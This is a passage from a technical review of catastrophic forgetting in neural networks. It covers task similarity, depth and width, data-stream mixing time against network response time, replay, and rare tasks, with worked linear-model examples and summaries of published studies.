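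The peak that Evron and colleagues found has another cause, since their model has no hidden units to recruit. It forgets most at intermediate angles between the inputs because perpendicular inputs don't interact, and parallel inputs require the same output when the tasks are jointly solvable.

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, avoid a single scale of similarity. They studied very wide ReLU networks that make the smallest change in weights that fits each new task. With one set of output weights for both tasks, a simplified version of their theory gives the error on A after training on B, as a fraction of the error of a network that outputs zero:

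$$2\,(\gamma_{\text{RF}}-\gamma_{\text{rule}}).$$

The first number measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features, and the second measures how similarly they use them. Learning one task causes little forgetting of the other if both numbers are high or both are low. The tasks conflict if they rely on the same features but use them differently.

If both tasks have the same whitened inputs and equally large targets, dividing Braun's formula by the error at zero output gives $2(1-\cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two correlation matrices. This is the same expression in the case where the tasks share all relevant features, so forgetting in that case depends only on the rule.

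Shan and colleagues tested the formula on sequences of image tasks, separately varying the proportion of images the tasks shared, the proportion of shared images that mattered for the answer, and the proportion whose labels changed sign. The formula accurately predicted forgetting after two tasks. Input overlap alone did not predict it, so a similarity measure that ignores the targets can't be used to identify which tasks will interfere. Over longer sequences, forgetting approached its limit quickly for similar tasks and slowly for dissimilar ones, even when forgetting after the second task was equally small.

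### Depth, width and the amount of feature learning

Similar differences in assumptions explain the conflicting results on depth. In a linear network with whitened inputs, depth changes the time course of forgetting but not the final amount. Shan and colleagues varied depth from one to nine hidden layers in sequences built from four image data sets and found that deeper networks always forgot less after the second task. Their theory assumes networks so wide that training barely changes the hidden weights. Depth then affects forgetting through the features that these nearly fixed layers produce, and in these sequences more layers reduced the conflict between tasks. But in sequences with little forgetting after two tasks, forgetting kept accumulating for longer in deeper networks, so depth had less effect on the final amount.

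In experiments, Mirzadeh and colleagues found the opposite, that depth worsened performance on task sequences. Graldi and colleagues argue that, under the usual ways of scaling weights and learning rates, deeper networks forget more because their hidden representations change more during training. When they used a scaling that keeps the amount of change the same at every depth, they saw no effect of depth in preliminary experiments.

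Their results for width follow the same pattern. They trained residual networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, split into successive tasks. Wider networks forgot less under a scaling that makes wide networks lazy, but not under one that keeps feature learning constant. They also varied feature learning directly, on a scale where values near 0 are lazy and 1 is rich. Forgetting was low and nearly constant up to a threshold, then rose sharply. At every width, average performance over all tasks was best at about 0.1 rather than nearer 0, because lazier networks learned each task less well.

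The best value moved towards 1 when the tasks were more similar. When each task contained many classes of images, more feature learning beyond a certain point reduced forgetting, apparently because the features from the first task also suited the later ones and barely had to change. Lazy learning therefore helps most when successive tasks differ. It gives no protection in the whitened linear case, where both tasks use all the same inputs and training on B replaces the whole map, however little the hidden layer changes.

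Width has a different effect again when each task has its own output weights. For one hidden layer, Shan and colleagues found three regimes, which depend on the number of examples per task divided by the number of hidden units. Below a ratio of 1, new output weights alone can fit B, so the hidden layer doesn't change and neither does performance on A. As the ratio rises past 1, the hidden layer has to change, but at first only in ways that have no effect through A's output weights. Performance on A is still unchanged, but the network fits B's training examples without generalizing to new ones.

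The network generalizes on B only above a second threshold, and it then partly forgets A. The threshold is $1/\gamma_{\text{sim}}^2$ examples per hidden unit, where $\gamma_{\text{sim}}$ is an overall similarity between the tasks that equals 1 if they are identical. At a similarity of 0.5, the threshold is four. If the similarity is negative, the network never gets past the middle regime, however much data it has. In that regime it remembers A perfectly, but what it learned from B is useless on new examples.

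## A data stream that changes slowly: learning time against mixing time

A network that switches permanently from task A to task B ends up with B's map, at least when both tasks have whitened inputs. Most data streams eventually return to old material, however. How much the network overwrites before then depends on the stream's mixing time and the time the network takes to respond to a change.

With a small learning rate, each example moves the weights only slightly, so the weights reflect an average over recent examples. If the stream mixes much faster than the network learns, that average is close to the long-run average over all sources, and the network overwrites little of what it has learned. If the stream mixes much more slowly, nearly all recent examples come from the current source, so the network fits that source and loses what it learned from the others.

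The 2013 solution assumes a fixed data set, so this argument is an inference from its equations. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) make a similar case for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*. They argue that an agent that updates faster than its environment mixes is biased towards the current task, and connect this bias to catastrophic forgetting.

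### A target that switches

A single mode is enough to put numbers on the argument. Let sources A and B both have whitened inputs but require different strengths of the same mode, $s+\delta$ and $s-\delta$. The stream switches source with a small probability $p$ per step, so the correlation between the targets at two moments $k$ steps apart is $e^{-k/T}$, with mixing time $T=1/(2p)$. Call the current target $m(t)$. A shallow network then follows

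$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=m(t)-u,\qquad u(t)=\frac1\tau\int_0^\infty e^{-a/\tau}\,m(t-a)\,da .$$

The mode strength is a weighted average of past targets, in which a target from $a$ steps ago has a weight proportional to $e^{-a/\tau}$. Its long-run mean is $s$. To find how far it strays from $s$, first calculate its covariance with the current target:

$$\frac1\tau\int_0^\infty e^{-a/\tau}\,\delta^2e^{-a/T}\,da=\delta^2\,\frac{T}{T+\tau}.$$

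In the long run, the average of $(u-s)^2$ is constant, and the differential equation then implies that it equals this covariance. The variance of the mode strength is therefore

$$V=\delta^2\,\frac{T}{T+\tau}.$$

The error on the present source averages $\tfrac12(\delta^2-V)$, and the error on the absent one $\tfrac12(\delta^2+3V)$. With $\tau=1000$ steps, and with errors in units of $\delta^2$, this gives:

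| Mixing time $T$ (steps) | $V$ as a share of $\delta^2$ | Error on the present source | Error on the absent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.495 | 0.515 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.005 | 1.985 |

The network can't avoid an error of 0.5 on average, because no single strength matches both targets. Slow mixing adds $\tfrac12V$ to that average and makes the error very uneven. In the slow limit, the error on the absent source approaches $2\delta^2$, the full loss that Braun and colleagues' formula gives for two maps that differ by $2\delta$.

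Slow mixing helps if only the current source matters. The error on that source falls from 0.495 to 0.005 as the mixing time grows. Riemer and colleagues mention an earlier proposal along these lines, to keep tracking the best local solution instead of trying to converge to one that is good everywhere.

The formula also shows how slow learning becomes if the learning rate is lowered to avoid interference. $V$ falls to 1% of $\delta^2$ when the time constant $\tau$ is 99 times the mixing time. For $T=1000$, a network with one hidden layer then needs about 615,000 steps to half-learn a mode of strength 0.5, starting from 0.001.

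### Why one mixing time is not enough

Two streams with the same average run length can cause very different amounts of interference. Suppose the source changes after exactly $L$ steps every time. The variance is then

$$V=\delta^2\left(1-\frac{2\tau}{L}\tanh\frac{L}{2\tau}\right).$$

For $L=2000$ and $\tau=1000$, this is 24% of $\delta^2$, compared with 50% for random runs that average 2,000 steps. For runs of 20 steps, it is 0.003%, compared with 1% for random runs with the same average. The values for random switching are higher mainly because it occasionally produces very long runs.

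A strictly alternating stream never mixes in the textbook sense, because its present state determines every later state, yet it hardly disturbs the network if its runs are short. A long mixing time can also overstate interference when only part of the stream changes slowly. For example, the target's variation might have two independent parts, one with 90% of the variance and a mixing time of 10 steps, the other with 10% and a mixing time of 100,000 steps. The slow part determines the mixing time of the whole stream. That mixing time alone would suggest a $V$ of 99%, but the true value is 11%. Interference in the linear model depends on how much of the target's variation is slow compared with the network's response, which the mixing time only summarizes.

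### Learned modes respond faster than they learned

If $\delta$ is small, a learned mode in a network with $D$ balanced weight matrices follows its target as in a shallow network, but with $\tau$ replaced by the response time $R$:

$$V\approx\delta^2\,\frac{T}{T+R},\qquad R=\frac{\tau}{D\,s^{2-2/D}} .$$

For a stream with $T=100$ and a network with $\tau=1000$:

| | $s=2$: response time | $s=2$: $V/\delta^2$ | $s=0.5$: response time | $s=0.5$: $V/\delta^2$ |
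|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1,000 | 9% | 1,000 | 9% |
| $D=2$ | 250 | 29% | 1,000 | 9% |
| $D=4$ | 88 | 53% | 707 | 12% |

In a deep network, the strongest modes are the most exposed to a slowly changing stream, while in a shallow network with whitened inputs, all modes are equally exposed. If each network's learning rate is scaled to its stability limit, the strongest mode responds equally fast at every depth. Compared with the $s=2$ mode in the same network, the $s=0.5$ mode responds equally fast in the shallow network, one quarter as fast with $D=2$, and one eighth as fast with $D=4$.

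With one hidden layer, the mode with $s=2$ takes about 1,900 steps to first reach half strength from 0.001, but only 250 to respond to a change once learned. Suppose the stream has a mixing time of 1,000 steps and $\delta=0.2$. While the mode is small, the logarithm of its strength grows at the rate $2m(t)/\tau$, so its growth during the plateau depends on the target's average over that whole period. The random order of the sources typically moves the half-learning time by only about 150 steps. After the mode has reached its target, the same stream makes it fluctuate with 80% of the full variance. An undisturbed learning curve early in training therefore does not guarantee that the network will retain what it learns. For a learned mode, we have to compare the mixing time with the response time, not the learning time.

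The approximation fails when the two sources require strengths of opposite sign, because a balanced mode stalls near zero when its target is reversed.

*Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a result that seems to contradict the claim about strong modes. Image classifiers trained on two tasks in sequence were more likely to remember the examples they had learned fastest, with a correlation of 0.995 between learning speed and remembering. The claim suggests the opposite, because deep linear networks learn strong modes fastest. Either of two explanations would reconcile the result with the formula. Fast response causes forgetting only if the target changes, and examples that a network learns quickly may depend on features that both tasks use in the same way. The experiment also counted correct classifications, and a strong mode can lose much of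 its strength before a different output becomes the largest. Neither explanation makes the formula a good guide to which individual examples a classifier will forget.

### When slow mixing does no lasting harm

The switching target applies only when the sources conflict. If one map fits them all, forgetting can fade even when the network trains on each source to convergence. In the earlier example of two compatible tasks at 45 degrees, the correct output for task A is 1, and a shallow network's output on A's input is 0.5 after one round of both tasks, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after ten. The final map is the same as for a shuffled stream. Slow mixing makes learning take longer, because each halving of the error requires another visit to both sources, so the total time grows with the length of the runs.

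If the sources overlap neither in their inputs nor in their hidden activity, the network doesn't need repetition to retain them. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2021) finds that a single-layer linear network can avoid forgetting when the input distributions have little in common and the target maps are similar. It also describes an effect called overshoot, in which performance on the old task collapses at first but partly recovers as training on the new task continues, so a longer run on one source does not always mean more forgetting of the other.

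### Fast gates and slow weights

A network can also have two response times, one shorter and one longer than the runs of its stream. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a linear network with several weight matrices side by side, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a gate:

$$\hat y=\sum_p c_p\,W_p\,x .$$

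Gradient descent trains both the gates $c_p$ and the matrices $W_p$. Penalties keep the gates from becoming negative and hold their total size near 1. In the main simulation, two tasks alternated in blocks of length 1, and the time constants were 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights. The network never received a signal indicating which task was active.

During the first few blocks, both matrices adapted to whichever task was active, and the network overwrote the old task at every switch. Small differences between the matrices then grew, because the matrix that fits the current task better has its gate opened further and so receives more of the next update. Eventually each matrix specialized in one task, and the network only had to change its gates after a switch. A version without the fast gates and the penalties kept relearning its weights in every block.

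Sandbrink and colleagues solved the switch exactly for a specialised network with symmetric tasks. Let $\bar c$ be the difference between the two gates, which goes from 1 to $-1$ during a switch, and let $\bar w$ measure specialisation, with 1 for matrices that each hold only their own task. Then

$$\bar w=\sqrt{1-\frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\,(1-\bar c^2)} .$$

With the time constants above, specialisation falls to 0.994 at the midpoint, where $\bar c=0$. If gates and weights were equally fast, it would fall to 0.71. The formula leaves out changes that move both matrices in the same direction, and these changes matter more when the gates are fast.

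When the total training time was held fixed, longer blocks led to more specialisation. This contradicts the simple argument that slower mixing always increases overwriting. The fast gates follow the current source, which protects the slow weights from being overwritten. Each block must last long enough for the gates to settle and for the weights to learn under the right gate setting. The same behaviour appeared in an ordinary linear network with two weight matrices, provided the second matrix learned faster and had similar penalties.

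Another way to exploit slowly changing data is to give the network a memory of recent activity. *Consequences of Slow Neural Dynamics for Incremental Learning* (2020) reports that temporally correlated data slow learning in feedforward networks, whose hidden activity depends only on the present input. The paper tests hidden units that mix their current input with a fading trace of earlier inputs, and a mechanism that clears the trace when the category changes. The trace should make stable features of the stream stand out, and clearing it should keep irrelevant activity from carrying over into the next category.

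### What statistics can learn from correlated data

A related question in statistical theory is how much information a correlated stream contains. The average of the switching target over $n$ steps has a variance of about $2T\delta^2/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $T$. With a mixing time of 1,000, an average over 100,000 steps is therefore only about as precise as an average of 50 independent draws. Many results on learning from dependent data include a similar reduction in the effective number of examples.

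Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, show that this reduction is often avoidable. They study least squares, which chooses the candidate function with the smallest squared error on all the data at once. If the true function is among the candidates, and no candidate's error is concentrated too heavily in rare large values, the mixing time affects only an initial burn-in period, after which the error falls about as fast as with independent examples. They also cite a proof by Nagaraj and colleagues that, for linear regression, the loss of effective examples is unavoidable in the worst case if no candidate is correct.

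This is the same division as between sources that one map can fit and sources that conflict. Slow mixing delays learning in the first case and causes lasting error in the second. But least squares keeps all the data and so can't forget, while ordinary gradient descent updates on each example and then discards it. The theorem therefore establishes what can be learned from a stream, but a network may still fail to retain it.

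Fast mixing does not guarantee that learning needs little data, either. Skórski (2026), in *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources*, considers a source of random bits in which the last $d$ bits determine the probability of the next one, and that probability differs from one half by at most $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ below 0.3, the number of bits needed to estimate every such probability to a given relative accuracy grows as $(\tfrac12-\epsilon)^{-d}$. The lower bound comes from sources that are almost memoryless, which mix as fast as any source can. They still take many bits to learn because the learner has to wait for the rarest pattern of $d$ bits. With $d=8$, a million bits cannot determine all the probabilities to better than about 4.5%.

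Skórski's result concerns estimation in general. In the linear network, a rare pattern contributes to a weak mode, which is learned slowly even if the stream is perfectly shuffled. With one hidden layer and $\tau=1000$, a mode with $s=0.01$ takes about 110,000 steps to grow from 0.001 to half its final strength.

All these results concern correlation between training examples. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead solves the learning dynamics for correlation between the steps of a single input sequence. This correlation affects only one term, the penalty for retaining past inputs. It changes what the network should remember within a sequence, and it exists even if the sequences arrive in random order.

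### Interleaved tasks

The order of training data can by itself cause a network to forget. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) gives the example of a simple network that classifies handwritten digits almost perfectly when they arrive in random order, but does far worse when it is trained on only zeros and ones in one session and other digits later. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that a network that forgets task A while training on task B can learn both when they are interleaved, so a lack of capacity isn't what causes the forgetting.

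Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, explored the range between those extremes. They randomly split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two tasks of five classes each and trained a 50-layer network on the tasks in alternation. The network had separate output weights for each task and received a signal indicating which to use, so the tasks could interfere only through the shared layers. Each run on one task lasted a single batch of 512 images, 1 to 15 passes over the task's images, or 90 passes, with only one switch in the last case. One pass took 48 batches. The total amount of training was the same in every condition, and they repeated each simulation 30 times.

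When the task changed after every batch, the network forgot essentially nothing. The longer it trained on one task before switching, the more it forgot. Forgetting increased further when one of the tasks was to recognise house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs. Both results agree with the argument, but the experiment did not measure the network's response time, so it could not test whether the transition occurs where the argument predicts.

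Mayo and colleagues used runs of fixed length and expected random lengths to add only noise. In the linear model, random lengths with the same average would cause more interference, so their results may understate the interference in a stream that switches unpredictably.

The networks also relearned an old task much faster than they first learned it, and relearning became faster with practice. Accuracy on the current task, averaged over training, was higher with longer runs, as the formula for the present source implies. The most informative simulation was longer, with runs of 15 passes, or 720 batches. The network forgot a good deal after early switches but eventually learned both tasks, which took more than twice the training that either would have needed alone. It also did well on new images, although its accuracy still dropped slightly after each switch.

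Before running this simulation, the researchers asked colleagues whether the network would ever learn both tasks, and opinion was about evenly divided. Their explanation is that the updates that damage the other task shrink as the errors shrink. The compatible linear tasks behave the same way. When the targets conflict, the error on the current source returns at every switch and the fluctuation never fades.

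### Tasks that recur at different rates

*Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to sequences of up to 1,000 tasks. Each task contained a random selection of classes from an image data set, and the network had to recognise all classes with one set of output weights. Each image always kept the same label, so a single function fitted every task. For the first few tasks, performance depended only on the classes the network had just seen. Over hundreds of two-class tasks, accuracy on handwritten digits approached that of a network trained on shuffled data.

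Much depended on how often a class returned. In one experiment with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, ten per task, the researchers gave each class its own frequency and varied the width of the network. Average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks was:

| Share of tasks that include the class | Narrowest network | Network 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4% | 32.0% |
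| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| below 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Greater width helped most with classes that returned every 10 to 100 tasks. Its smaller benefit for rarer classes is weaker evidence about mixing than it seems, because a class that appears in 0.5% of the tasks has longer gaps between appearances but also only about five appearances in total. The next section describes an experiment on rare examples that varies the gap itself.

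Two modifications made accumulation more reliable. The first blocked updates to the output weights of classes absent from the current task, which removes one direct route for interference. The second dropped momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each update. After a task switch, that sum still points towards the previous task. Mayo and colleagues likewise reduced forgetting by resetting momentum whenever the task changed.

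Lesort and colleagues also varied how long the network trained on each task. With CIFAR-10 and 1,000 tasks, more passes per task improved accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. The larger total amount of training partly explains the initial improvement, but it cannot explain the later decline, when extra passes made the network forget more than it learned.

Research in cognitive science has found that, in natural settings, the probability of meeting a task again falls as a power of the time since it last occurred. In *Natural Mitigation of Catastrophic Interference*, Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2024) trained networks in simulated environments with this property and found that the environments reduced interference more than existing methods for preventing it. Such a stream has many short gaps and a few very long ones, so it has no single timescale. As in the linear example with a fast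 part and a slow part, frequent early returns can keep interference low even when the longest gaps far exceed the response time. Because this benefit comes from the environment, it does not help someone whose data arrive in a less favourable order.

### Interference in reinforcement learning

Slow mixing is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning, because an agent's next observation usually resembles its last and its own behaviour affects what it sees. Riemer and colleagues prove that, in environments that grow in a certain regular way, the mixing time increases at least as a power of the number of states, because the agent spends longer in each region before moving to the next. To evaluate its behaviour without bias, the agent would have to wait about one mixing time between updates, which is impractical in a large environment.

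Riemer and colleagues measured mixing times with trained agents that switched at random among seven Atari video games. They defined the mixing time as the number of steps until the average reward stays within a given error of its long-run value. It grew in proportion to the number of games and to the time spent in each. Extrapolating to a common test of continual learning, with six games and 50 million steps per game, gives about 5 billion steps for an error of 10% and 15 billion for an error of 5%. These are 17 and 50 times the length of one pass through the six games. Both figures exceed the time over which correlations decay, because they also include the steps needed to estimate an average accurately. Riemer and colleagues did not measure forgetting in these games themselves, but they cite earlier studies in which agents' scores on such sequences rose and fell sharply.

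They did train agents in a simpler environment, a grid of $10\times10\times10$ positions in which the goal changed at fixed intervals. Agents learned a single goal almost perfectly within 10,000 steps. With many goals and long intervals, they did little better than random movement. But if the goal changes only every 10,000 steps, an agent trained for 10,000 steps never encounters a second goal, so the poor results with long intervals reflect both forgetting and a lack of experience.

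Interference also occurs within a single game. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, waited until an agent's score stopped improving, then made a copy that began every episode where the original had got stuck. The copy had its own weights, so what it learned about later stages couldn't damage the original's play in earlier ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, the original stopped at 6,600 points and the copy reached as many as 14,500. Across all the Atari games, the median improvement was 25% for copies of the advanced agent Rainbow and 17% for copies of the simpler DQN. Training Rainbow for twice as long gave an improvement of only 3.3%, and doubling its network size gave at most 7.4%.

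The copy also practised only the later stages, so part of its gain may come from more relevant experience. A second measurement gives more direct evidence of interference. The researchers divided games into segments by score, trained the agent on one segment and checked its predictions in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments made predictions worse in all the others. In *Pong*, where the copy hadn't improved on the original, training on one segment mostly improved predictions everywhere. Both games produce correlated data, so the difference must lie in how their segments overlap.

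Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, isolated the role of overlap between features. Their agents trained for 10,000 steps in one room, where the goal was up and to the right, then for 70,000 in another, where it was down and to the left, and then returned to the first. An agent with separate features for the two rooms had no interference. Of two agents with ordinary neural networks, one never recovered its best behaviour after returning, and the other relearned the first room more slowly than it had learned it from scratch. This slower relearning amounts to negative savings, the opposite of what Mayo and colleagues found. The rooms required partly opposite movements, and savings also become negative in the linear model when a second task reverses the first.

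### Replay

Replay means storing past examples and training on them again along with new ones. This shortens the mixing time of the training data, however long the world's mixing time is. If every training example is drawn at random from the last $B$ examples, successive examples are nearly independent and the network easily averages over them.

The contents of the store still drift. When $B$ is much larger than $T$, the average target in the store has a variance of about $2T\delta^2/B$. With a mixing time of 1,000 steps, the variance is 0.2% of $\delta^2$ for a store of a million examples, but 74% for a store of 1,000, because most of the examples in the smaller store tend to come from the same source. Replay works in the linear model if the store spans many mixing times, or if it is designed to keep examples from old sources.

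The second condition can fail in Atari agents. DQN and Rainbow both use replay, yet Fedus and colleagues found interference in most games. Rainbow samples experiences with large prediction errors more often, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* this made the training data swing back and forth between stages of the game. Random sampling does not fully solve the problem, because an agent may spend a long time exploring the edge of what it knows and fill its replay buffer with examples from there.

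Replay also takes a lot of computation if it covers every earlier class. Lesort and colleagues replayed only classes that returned every 10 to 100 tasks. They reasoned that more frequent classes did not need replay and rarer ones would take too much computation. This added 21% to the computation, against 873% for replaying all earlier classes. On a set of 100 image classes, it gave higher average accuracy than random replay with the same budget, though the difference over ten repetitions was only just significant ($p=0.04$).

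A small amount of replay can do harm. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Replay can provably increase forgetting*, prove this for shallow linear models, even when the data contain no noise and one map fits every task. A small example constructed here shows how. Let the correct weights be $(1,1,1)$. Task A has the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, each with output 1, and a network that starts from zero learns the weights $(1,1,0)$. Task B has the input $(3,1,1)$ and the output 5. The results of training on B depend on what the network replays from A:

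| Replayed from task A | Weights after task B | Summed squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $(1.27,\,1.09,\,0.09)$ | 0.08 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,\,1.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.25 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(1.3,\,1,\,0.1)$ | 0.09 |
| both | $(1,\,1,\,1)$ | 0 |

Without replay, most of the correction for B goes into the first weight, where B's input is largest, so a small change is enough. Replaying $(1,0,0)$ holds that weight fixed. The other two weights must then change much more, which damages the output for $(0,1,0)$. Replaying one of the two examples at random doubles the expected error, but replaying both removes it. One example doesn't represent task A, so adding it to the training data doesn't make the data resemble the long-run distribution.

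Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that such increases can occur with randomly chosen examples as well as worst-case ones, and even when the tasks are close. They find similar behaviour in neural networks, including on a simple sequence of tasks built from handwritten digits.

Even when replay helps, mixing as fast as possible need not be the best schedule. Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2025), in *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, calculated the best order of examples for a nonlinear student like the one Lee and colleagues studied. After learning task 1 almost perfectly, the student had a fixed number of steps to learn task 2 and could replay task 1 at any time. The best schedule always began with task 2 alone and added replay later. It left a lower average error than strict alternation.

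A likely reason is that an example the network already gets right produces almost no update, so replay at the start wastes steps that could go to the new task. The formula for the switching target does not capture this because it describes a stream that has run for a long time, whereas Mori and colleagues minimize the error at a deadline. Without replay, the final error was highest for tasks of intermediate similarity, as Lee and colleagues had found, but with the best replay schedule it was lowest for those tasks. A simplified version of the schedule, which trains on the new task before starting replay, also worked well on a dataset of clothing images.

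## Rare tasks in nonlinear networks and language models

Networks with nonlinear units often learn in steps too, although they have no single matrix whose modes could explain them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces these steps to the fact that the output of a layer, linear or nonlinear, is a sum over interchangeable units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in a text).

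### From one saddle point to the next

When a network with one hidden unit has reached its lowest possible error, copying the unit and splitting the output weight between the two copies gives a wider network that computes the same function. The gradient is still zero, so the wider network's training can stall there. Units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave like a network with one unit, stall at a saddle point, and then behave like a network with two. Each time this happens, a linear network gains rank, a ReLU network gains kinks, and an attention model gains heads.

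Training follows such a path only if something holds the remaining units or modes back. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the cause is the data, because modes with larger correlation strengths grow exponentially faster. In a simplified attention layer, the cause is differences in the starting weights. Each head grows roughly as $dv/dt=v^2$, as does each weight in a chain of three at first. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only at 0.08. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

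This difference led Zhang and colleagues to predictions that their simulations confirmed:

| Change | Linear network | Simplified attention |
|---|---|---|
| more hidden units or heads | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| correlation strengths closer together | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| all correlation strengths equal | only the first plateau remains | several plateaus remain |

Larger random starting weights also shorten the plateaus. Networks with tanh units are an exception to the stepwise pattern. They are nearly linear while their weights are small, so the strongest mode still grows first, but no mechanism then leads them to the next saddle point. A tanh network closely matched the linear curves in the 2013 simulation, but may not do so on other tasks. The analysis of how training moves between saddle points is also partly heuristic and covers only two layers of weights,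 with simulations and a conjecture for deeper networks.

### ReLU networks as linear pathways

For a fixed set of active ReLU units, a network's output is a linear function of its input. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) use this to match a ReLU network with a gated linear network, which is a set of linear pathways that are each on for some examples and off for others. Each pathway learns only from the correlations in the examples for which it is on.

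In the simplest task, each of four inputs has two coordinates that are 1 or $-1$. The target depends on whether the two are equal, so no linear boundary in these coordinates can separate the classes. A third coordinate is $\Delta$ for one class and $-\Delta$ for the other, so a linear boundary exists whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. If one pathway handles both examples of a class, their first two coordinates cancel, which leaves a correlation strength of $2\Delta$. A pathway for a single example has strength $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$. The shared pathway is stronger if $\Delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. Simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever arrangement learned faster. When $\Delta$ was between 0 and 0.82, they learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have been enough.

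In a larger task, the network received an item and one of three contexts and had to output the item's properties, some of which depended on the context. The ReLU network behaved like four pathways, one that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts. No hidden unit served only one context, because a pathway that is on for more examples has stronger correlations and learns faster. With four or five contexts, each specialised pathway was on in all contexts but one. This sharing speeds up learning, but training on one context alone would change weights that other contexts use.

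In these tasks, the pathways were fixed from the start of training. With a second hidden layer, the timing varied across 100 runs because the weights did not always align with the data at the same time. The method also explains little if a network needs nearly as many pathways as it has units.

The linear theory correctly predicts that, in these cases, stronger correlations speed up learning within a pathway and small starting weights lengthen plateaus. Its prediction that extra width makes no difference fails for attention. Neither paper tests the formulas for response time or forgetting.

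### A mixture of common and rare tasks

Width has a further effect when a network doesn't have enough units for everything in its data. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to the loss of language models of different sizes. If they continue to hold, a small model's loss levels off even with unlimited data, and a sufficiently large model gets below that level with finite data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of width with a mixture of linear tasks, which helps to identify what the small model fails to learn.

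Each example belongs to one of $K$ tasks, and task $k$ appears with frequency $\pi_k$. The inputs are whitened. A shared first matrix maps them to $N$ hidden units, and each task has its own output matrix, which the network uses only on that task's examples. The target of a task consists of several features, each a separate direction of the input, and the tasks do not share directions. Let $c$ be the variance that a feature contributes to the target. (Huang and colleagues write $\lambda$, which here already means input variance.)

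If the output matrices are always optimal for the current hidden layer, learning a feature completely lowers the average error by its utility,

$$\pi c .$$

The best network with $N$ hidden units therefore keeps the $N$ features with the largest utilities. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features with variances $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\tfrac1{16},\tfrac1{25}$ and so on. Their utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature with variance 1, so its utility is 0.05. A network with four hidden units learns the first four features of the common task and nothing of the rare one, although it could easily learn the rare task if trained on that task alone. With a fifth unit, it also learns the rare feature.

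Huang and colleagues confirmed the ranking in simulations with 32 tasks. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help narrow networks learn the features they had missed. When rare tasks also had more features, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

### The pull of common tasks

The paper also proves a bound on the gradient from the common tasks. Let $\delta$ be the part of their weighted variance that the hidden layer does not yet capture, and let $\mu_1$ be the largest utility among their features. The size of the gradient is then at most

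$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\delta}.$$

A wide network can make $\delta$ small, and the gradient from its common tasks is then small. But a narrow network that already holds the best $N$ common features has a common-task gradient of zero despite its large $\delta$, because no small change to its weights would lower the common error. The bound alone therefore doesn't distinguish wide networks from narrow ones.

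The difference appears when a rare example disturbs the weights. Let $\mu_N$ be the utility of the weakest common feature in the hidden layer, and let that feature's unit turn by a small angle $\theta$ towards a rare feature with utility $\pi_rc_r$. The error changes by $(\mu_N-\pi_rc_r)\sin^2\theta$. For small angles, gradient descent therefore gives

$$\tau\frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\,(\pi_rc_r-\mu_N)\,\theta .$$

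The rare feature takes over the unit if its utility is greater than $\mu_N$, and otherwise fades. The critical width, five in the example, is the smallest $N$ for which $\mu_N$ is at most $\pi_rc_r$.

Between appearances of the rare task, only common examples arrive, so the term $\pi_rc_r$ vanishes and the angle shrinks by the factor $e^{-2\eta\mu_NG}$ over a gap of $G$ steps. (The utilities now refer to the data in the gap, where the common task's frequency is 1.) For one hidden unit and $\mu_1=1$, this is the factor $e^{-2\eta G}$ derived in the paper. With $\eta=0.001$ and a gap of 1,280 steps, 8% of the angle remains with one hidden unit, 53% with two and 85% with four. But even with four units, the rare feature eventually fades, because the common tasks remove slightly more between appearances than the rare examples add.

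The comparison between mixing time and response time applies here in another form. The gap must be short compared with the time common tasks take to reclaim a unit, which is $\tau/(2\mu_N)$ in this model. Extra width lengthens that time.

### Varying the gap at a fixed frequency

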